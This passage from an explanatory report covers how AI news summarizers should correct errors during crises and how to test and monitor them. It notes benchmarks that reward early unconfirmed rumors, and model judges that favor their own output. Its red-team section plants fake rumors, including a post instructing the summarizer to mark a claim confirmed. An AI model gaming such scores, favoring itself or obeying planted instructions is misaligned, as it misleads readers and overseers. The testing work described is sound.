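Reminding people of the old claim in the correction also helps. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tracked people's eye movements as they read invented news reports. When the correction explicitly restated the original claim, the claim had less influence afterward, and people remembered the retraction and the true cause better, probably because they noticed the conflict between the two versions. The third sentence of the 6:50 alert provides this reminder.

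The evidence is less clear for accusations against a person. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man named John, including a damaging one that the researchers later retracted for some participants. The results were mixed on whether the retracted accusation still affected people's impressions of him. The participants were also rating a fictional man in a laboratory, so the experiments can't show what happens to a real man whose neighbors have read that he is a killer.

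### Who should deliver the correction

The company that published the error is probably the best one to correct it. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who became an executioner for the Islamic State group. Participants then saw a retraction from CBC, a third party's doubts about the story, both or neither. The changes below are relative to the group that saw neither, on four-point scales.

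| What people saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| A third party's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, third party first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Of the people who saw neither message, 63 percent thought the story was accurate, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the third party's doubts and 19 percent of those who saw CBC's retraction. The retraction had a large effect on belief (*d* = 0.91) and a small one on trust (*d* = 0.12).

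The comparison favors CBC somewhat, because its message admitted that the reporting had fallen short, while the third party only asked why CBC had relied on such a source. A fact-checker with proof might do better. Adding the third party's doubts to the retraction made it less effective, perhaps because the combination confused readers. A summarizer should therefore send one clear correction without attaching skeptical posts.

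*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) describes a similar test with a chatbot. In it, 120 people chatted with a friendly bot named Drew, which made a false statement about nutrition or sleep. An expert bot, a web page or Drew itself then corrected the statement. All three reduced belief in it about equally. People who saw Drew correct itself rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 when the expert bot made the correction and 4.76 when the web page did.

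The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why CBC lost trust by correcting itself and Drew apparently did not. Freitag and colleagues compared people who learned of the error with people who did not, whereas everyone in the chatbot experiment learned of it. Admitting a mistake probably lowers trust a little compared with nobody noticing, but among users who like the product, it probably lowers trust less than having someone else expose the mistake. The chatbot experiment was small, and its reported statistics imply that the trust analysis included only 102 people. Its results also may not apply to news summaries, because readers have not had a friendly conversation with the summarizer.

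Retractions do not always work as well as CBC's. A 2023 review by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 245 results from 75 studies of false claims about science. It found that corrections had an average effect of only *d* = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues dispute that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that debunking tends to work less well for science than in other fields. Whichever side is right, a report about a bridge is simpler than most scientific controversies, and few readers will be attached to the false version.

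The effect of a correction can also fade. In a British experiment with 1,841 people, a fact-check of a claim about immigration and the health service changed beliefs, but this effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. This is another reason to leave the notice on the page after the first day.

### When repeating the claim does harm

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), reports that it is fairly rare for people to double down on a false belief when corrected. Publishers once worried that corrections would often backfire in this way, because people might defend a belief that matters to their identity, or because repeating the false claim might make it familiar and easier to believe. Repeating a claim without correcting it does increase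 belief, most of all in the first few exposures, so an early correction is more useful than a late one.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) identified the remaining risk that a correction might introduce a claim to people who had never heard it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people. Some participants read, for example, that a footballer's absence was not due to a failed drug test, without having seen the claim that it was. Such corrections did not increase reliance on the claim, either immediately or after a week. But in the third experiment, the researchers deliberately made the correction hard to believe and found mixed evidence that it backfired.

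A summarizer can therefore repeat the bridge claim in its correction with little risk. The risk is greater when many readers distrust the source of the correction, as they may when a government denies its own mistake. The summarizer should then show evidence that does not come from the government.

These experiments measure average belief, which is a poor guide when the claim accuses someone. Suppose a summary wrongly named a man as a suspect, 2,000 people saw the name before the program removed it, and the page now has 500,000 readers. A correction at the top of the page would show the name to 498,000 people for the first time. Nearly all of them might believe the correction, but a few who didn't could threaten him. The program should send the correction to the readers who saw the name and tell everyone else, "We removed a name from this summary at 7:10 pm. Police say that person is not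 a suspect."

The case for naming a wrongly accused person in a correction is stronger once their name has spread widely. After the Bondi attack, people shared the photograph of a Sydney man who had the same first and last name as one of the alleged gunmen. He posted a video to clear himself, according to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*. A prominent correction could have helped him more than silence. If the company can reach the person, it should ask whether they want a correction, because they have to live with the result.

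### True claims that the summary denied or left out

A false reassurance can be more dangerous than a false alarm. If the summary had said at 6:21 that the road bridge was standing, and the sensor had turned out to be repeating old data, drivers might have gone into the river.

The program should therefore need much weaker evidence to withdraw a reassurance than to withdraw a warning. Under the assumptions used earlier for a flooded road, a warning is worth publishing once the danger is more than about 14 percent likely. The program can use the same threshold to remove a sentence saying that the road is safe. Without waiting for confirmation that a bridge has fallen, it can write, "We said at 6:21 pm that Mill Road bridge was standing. That may be wrong. Do not use the bridge."

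In experiments with more than 6,600 people in Britain, Italy and Germany, comments that called true news false made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing. When evidence shows that a denied claim is true, the correction should say so directly, as in "The video is genuine". The wording "reports that the video is fake are false" makes readers work out two negatives. The correction should also clear any witness the summary cast doubt on.

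X's Community Notes can't publicly confirm that a video is genuine when thousands of people call it fake. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) explains that contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but such a note can't earn the "Helpful" status that X requires before showing it to everyone. In March 2022 X stopped assigning any status to these notes, after observing that raters often marked them unhelpful because the post didn't need a note. X resumed assigning statuses to them later that year, but did not restore "Helpful".

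If the summary left out a claim that later proves true, the program should publish the claim at once, with the times of the first report and the confirmation, so that readers do not mistake an old event for a new one. It should also notify people who asked about the claim and were told that no evidence supported it. The company can record how long it held the claim and why, so that it can detect a pattern of late warnings.

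### What companies do now

X and Meta notify some people about corrections to users' posts. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later gets a helpful note, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you* (2026). In July 2026 Musk said X would start sending these notices as direct messages, but gave no date. Meta introduced alerts for people who had liked, shared or commented on a post that was later corrected, as Adiele (2025) reports in *Meta Expands Community Notes With Alerts on Corrected Posts*.

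These notices miss people who read a post without reacting to it, as most readers of a summary would. They also arrive late. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. For a typical health post in *Beyond the Crowd*, writing and rating a note took more than 17 hours, so waiting another 24 hours would put the notification nearly two days after the post. A summarizer can correct its own text without waiting for a crowd to agree.

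The financial news company Bloomberg has visibly corrected AI summaries, although they summarize its own articles, not social media posts. It had corrected at least three dozen in 2025 by late March, according to The New York Times, quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One summary gave the wrong date for a set of tariffs, although the article below it had the right one.

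The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed a summary after publication. In one notice, Bloomberg explained that the summary had failed to attribute a statement about when tariffs would start. In another, it cited only an "inaccuracy", so people who had read the summary could not tell which claim was wrong. Bloomberg said its journalists had full control over the summaries, but in *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025), staff said they could not stop the tool from publishing errors.

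X's AI stories, which summarize live posts, have no field for corrections, and neither X nor Google appears to publish a log of changes to its AI summaries. A company that buys X's stories can tell from the time of the last update that one has changed, but it has to save the old text and compare the two versions to find out whether X added a detail or retracted a reported death.

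## Testing a summarizer before and during a crisis

A designer can find many errors before the next crisis by replaying an earlier one. In a replay test, the program receives recorded posts in the order they arrived, with its clock set to the time of the event. The tester saves the summary at set times, such as 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes after the first post, along with every headline and alert the program would have sent.

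The tester needs a recording made during the event. People delete posts when they learn they were wrong, as many did with the hospital rumor in Hamburg, so a stream collected a week later contains fewer false claims than the live stream did. The recording should also include sensor readings, official statements and linked web pages as they were at each moment.

The tester then scores each saved summary against two answer keys. One lists what the evidence supported when the summary was written, and the other lists what later proved true. The people who write the first key should see only the evidence available by then, because the outcome can seem obvious to anyone who knows it.

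The bridge example shows why both keys matter. At 6:10 pm two accounts said the bridge had collapsed, but the road bridge was open. "Unconfirmed: two people say Mill Road bridge is down" summarized the evidence well. "Mill Road bridge is open" would have been true only by luck, since nobody had checked. If only the second key were used, the lucky summary would score higher, and tuning the program to that score would train it to deny reports without evidence. Luck evens out over thousands of unrelated claims, but a single crisis rarely produces that many, and fifty of its claims may all depend on one police statement.

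Douglas and colleagues did not test the accuracy of their earthquake scores because reliable labels are usually unavailable during a crisis. But the most recent earthquake they studied was in 2021, so a tester could now find out what happened to many of the roads and buildings mentioned in the posts.

### What the shared tests score

Researchers have built shared tests to compare programs on the same events. The longest-running series comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Temporal Summarization track ran from 2013 to 2015 and covered 46 events, according to *CrisisFACTS* (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023). Programs read a stream of web documents in time order and chose sentences to publish as updates.

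Assessors read the edit history of each event's Wikipedia article and listed the facts a good summary should contain, which they called nuggets. Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, in *TREC 2015 Temporal Summarization Track Overview*, give the formula that discounts late information:

L = 1 − (2/π) × arctan(delay / 6 hours)

L multiplies the credit for the nugget and depends on the delay between the Wikipedia edit and the program's update. An update with no delay gets full credit, one half an hour late gets 95 percent, one six hours late gets half, and one a day late gets 16 percent. Such a small penalty for a half-hour delay may suit someone following the news, but not a driver approaching a broken bridge. If credit halved after 10 minutes instead of six hours, an update half an hour late would get 20 percent.

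An update that appears before the Wikipedia edit has a negative delay and can earn up to twice the normal credit. A program can therefore raise its score by publishing an unconfirmed rumor that turns out to be true. If the rumor is false and matches no nugget, it counts as irrelevant, so accusing an innocent man is penalized no more than an off-topic sentence. The overview also describes no rule for statements that Wikipedia editors later removed, so an early error in an article could have been counted as a correct answer.

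*TREC 2014 Temporal Summarization Track Overview* (Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) lists modeling the reliability of information among the track's aims, and the track's events included the Boston Marathon bombing. But none of its measures covered reliability, and the combined score depended little on speed. For the 2013 floods in eastern Australia, a program that published its first update 86 hours into the event scored 0.099, almost twice the 0.053 of one that published its first after 3 hours.

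CrisisFACTS, which ran at TREC in 2022 and 2023, was designed for emergency responders. Programs read posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, along with news articles, and produced a list of facts for each day of a disaster. Each fact came with a time, an importance score and a list of the posts the program had selected as support. A summarizer should also record the supporting posts for each statement, so that a tester can trace a false statement to the post it came from.

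However, the 2023 scores did not depend on whether the listed posts supported the fact. In *CrisisFACTS 2023*, Buntain, Horne and colleagues report that assessors could label a fact useful, poor, redundant or out of date, but not false. The answer key came from the programs' own output, and when assessors disagreed about a fact, the more favorable label counted. If several programs repeated a false report of a collapsed bridge and one assessor found it useful, the report could enter the key, and programs that had left it out would lose points.

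The best program in 2023 used GPT-3.5 and scored 0.175 out of 1 for coverage. The runner-up, described in *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024), used a Llama model and scored 0.160, about twice the average. Buntain and colleagues suggest that coverage scores were low partly because the answer key may have counted different wordings of the same fact as separate facts. The test ended because no experienced team was available to run it in 2024.

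A newer test, *SoMe* (Xue, Cui and colleagues, 2025), uses live-style social media streams. Language models with search tools summarized 154 popular events from late 2024 and early 2025, drawing on 7.9 million posts. Another model graded each summary for accuracy and completeness against a human-reviewed reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 36.2. Today's models would probably score higher, but the grading would still miss errors that were corrected before the final summary. It compares one finished summary with the final account of the event, so a program could call an innocent man a bomber for four hours and lose no points if its last version left him out.

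SoMe tests misinformation detection in a separate task, in which models judge individual posts and can consult a library of reports. The highest accuracy was 51 percent. A model could do well on both tasks without having to decide what a summary should do with a doubtful claim.

The tests of 2026 mostly measure skills other than handling unverified claims. *NTS-CoT* (2026) improved on an earlier language-model method for writing news timelines by up to 23 percent in word overlap with reference timelines and up to 10 percent in matching dates. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models on questions about newly collected news events. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes checking whether each sentence of an answer is supported by the document it cites, which doesn't establish whether the document is right.

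An older study, *MTLTS* (2021), came closer to scoring how a crisis summarizer handles rumors. It used PHEME, a collection of rumor threads from breaking news, and a measure of trustworthiness called V-Ratio. When the summarizer used another program's predictions about which tweets were reliable, its V-Ratio rose by 11.9 percent overall. However, V-Ratio only measures which tweets the summarizer selects, not whether the summary keeps a hedge or how soon a correction appears.

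### Seven measures

A tester who wants to know whether a summarizer handles unverified claims well therefore has to add measures to the shared tests.

| Measure | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| False claims stated as fact | Share of the stream's false claims that any saved version, headline or alert asserted without a hedge |
| Urgent true claims missed | Share of urgent true claims that did not appear while people could still act on them |
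| Delay | Time from the first post about a claim to its first appearance in the summary |
| Calibration | How closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true |
| Hedges kept | Share of claims recorded as uncertain that still carry their hedge in the published text |
| Supporting citations | Share of cited sentences that the linked source fully supports |
| Time to correction | Time from the first good evidence of an error to a notice reaching people who saw it |

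The Brier score summarizes the quality of a set of probabilities in one number:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. A lower score is better. Stating 50 percent every time gives 0.25, and perfect predictions give 0. A program gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually estimates rather than exaggerating it.

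Checking hedges and citations by hand is slow, but language models can do much of it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to split news summaries into sentences and label each one as supported, contradicted or unverifiable from the source article. Its labels matched human labels for 94 percent of 880 sentences, while two people who independently labeled a subset agreed on 87 percent. Social media posts are messier than news articles, so testers should also compare the model's labels with human ones on crisis posts. The model that checks the summaries should be different from the one that writes them, because *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) warns that models used as judges can favor their own output.

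### One hundred claims, two policies

Suppose a recorded crisis contains 100 claims, of which 70 later prove true and 30 false. Twenty of the true claims are urgent and useful only within 30 minutes. One program immediately reports every claim as 70 percent likely, but mistakenly states one claim in ten as fact. The other publishes a claim only when someone confirms it, and drops it after two hours without confirmation. Half of the true claims are confirmed within those two hours, at a steady rate, and an official wrongly confirms one false claim.

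| Measure | Reports at once with hedges | Waits for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims mentioned at all | 30 | 1 |
| False claims stated as fact | 3 | 1 |
| True claims never reported | 0 | 35 |
| Urgent true claims missed | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Median delay for true claims reported | None | 50 minutes |
| Brier score, published claims only | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brier score, all 100 claims, with silence counted as 0 percent | 0.22 | 0.36 |

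The waiting program does better on false claims and the hedging program on speed and coverage. The Brier score can favor either one, depending on how the tester treats silence. If the tester scores only published claims, the waiting program scores very well, because 35 of its 36 statements were right. If the tester counts silence as calling a claim false, the waiting program scores worse than the hedging program, because it left out 35 true claims. Some readers will take silence as a denial and others won't, so the tester should report both scores.

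Apart from its lost hedges, the first program is perfectly calibrated, since it assigns claims a 70 percent probability and 70 percent of them are true. But using the same probability each time doesn't help readers tell which claims are more likely to be true. A program that assigned 90 percent to every true claim and 20 percent to every false one would have a Brier score of 0.02.

Which policy does less harm depends on what the claims are about. Under the invented harm scores from the flood example, if all 100 claims report flooded roads, the hedging program scores about 1,150 and the waiting program at least 3,500. If all 100 name suspects, the hedging program scores about 6,070 and the waiting program at most 550. Averaging hazards and names would hide this difference, so the tester should report results for each kind of claim separately.

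Thirty false claims are also too few to show that a program is safe. A program that states 1 in 50 false claims as fact has a 55 percent chance of handling all 30 without an error. The tester needs recordings from many crises, because a program that mishandles one claim in a crisis tends to mishandle others from the same crisis.

### When the model already knows the ending

A test that replays the Boston bombing would overrate almost any current model, because the model's training data probably included articles saying that Sunil Tripathi was innocent. Researchers call this problem leakage. The Temporal Summarization track banned models trained on data from after an event. Today's language models would break that rule for every event the track used.

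Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give a false rumor a 60 percent chance of being true, for a Brier penalty of 0.36. If memory moves its estimate halfway to the truth, to 30 percent, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* and show that, under the same assumptions, leakage inflates scores most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well. Famous crises with well-known false rumors fit this description.

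A common check for memorization compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie found this check unreliable. They tested five models only on questions settled after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorized the answers. Four still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, probably because a model knows more about the world close to the end of its training. Comparing the model with one whose training ended before all the test events gives better evidence, if both models' knowledge goes out of date in the same way.

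Web search can also expose a replay of a past crisis to information from after the event. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before a set date, using about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The searches returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated old pages, such as a 2016 article with a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023. On a subset of 93 questions, pages with strong leaks improved a model's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.11 (lower is better). A replay should therefore search only copies of pages saved at the time.

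Telling the model to forget what happened later does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found substantial leakage of this kind with standard prompts. Its method of detecting leaks is useful for replays. The method splits the model's stated reasons into separate claims and works out when each one became known. If a summary at 6:10 pm relies on something that nobody reported until 8 pm, the tester has found a leak.

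The choice of recordings can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions chosen with hindsight may reveal the outcomes. If every recording comes from a real disaster, a program can score well by treating every alarm as true. The tester should include recordings of false alarms and ordinary days.

The same paper describes the ideal test as asking about future events and scoring the answers as those events resolve. Designers can test a summarizer this way by running it during real crises without publishing its output. The outcomes can't be in the model's training data, but it may take years to gather enough cases of attacks and earthquakes, so designers also need to replay past crises.

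### Planted rumors and other languages

Old recordings don't contain the newest methods of deception. A tester can add them by planting invented rumors in a private copy of the stream, never on a real platform. One rumor might appear in 300 posts, each worded differently by a language model. Another might come with three fake witnesses, an invented police statement or a web page made to look like a local newspaper. A post could also contain an instruction for the summarizer to mark the claim as confirmed.

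The tester should run the stream several times with each rumor and several times without it, because a summarizer's output varies between runs. A consistent difference between the two sets of runs shows the rumor's effect. The tester can also add fake witnesses one at a time to find how many it takes before the summarizer states the rumor as fact. The test should include true claims with genuine evidence, because otherwise a summarizer that rejects everything unfamiliar would pass.

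A summarizer that passes tests in English may fail in other languages. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* points out that summarization tests still concentrate on English news and dialogue, and that their results may not hold for languages with less data. SoMe uses mostly English and Chinese.

Hedges are easy to lose in translation because languages express doubt differently. In Turkish, "köprü yıkıldı" means that the bridge collapsed, while "köprü yıkılmış" suggests that the writer heard about it or inferred it. A translation might turn both into "the bridge has collapsed", so native speakers should write and check the test cases, and the tester should report results for each language separately. The tester could also give the program the same evidence in two languages to see whether the support level changes, since Grok described the same fake missile video differently in English and Arabic.

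### Monitoring a live summary and stopping it

During a live crisis nobody yet knows which claims are true, so the operator cannot calculate a Brier score or count false claims. The operator can still measure whether hedges and citations survive, because that only requires comparing the published text with the program's records. Software can check every sentence, and a person can check a random sample for errors the software missed. If 5 percent of sentences have lost their hedge, a sample of 10 has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance.

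One editor cannot approve everything in advance, because 100 new claims an hour would leave only 36 seconds for each. The program should send the editor the claims that could do the most harm, such as names, accusations against groups and anything about to go out as an alert, and hold them until the editor decides. It should also automatically stop publishing and call the editor if several hedges disappear from its summaries within a few minutes.

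The editor needs to be able to stop one claim, all claims of one kind or the entire summary without asking a manager first. A stop must also apply to headlines, queued alerts and the feed that other companies use, or a false claim will keep spreading after it leaves the main page. Official safety instructions should stay up. A second person should approve the restart, because whoever is under pressure to restore the service may overlook the fault.

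The company should practice this before a crisis by planting an error in a private copy of the system without warning the editor. It can then time how long the editor takes to notice the error, stop it and send a correction to test phones. Otherwise the company may discover too late, as Hawaii's emergency agency did, that it has no standard way to withdraw a false alert.
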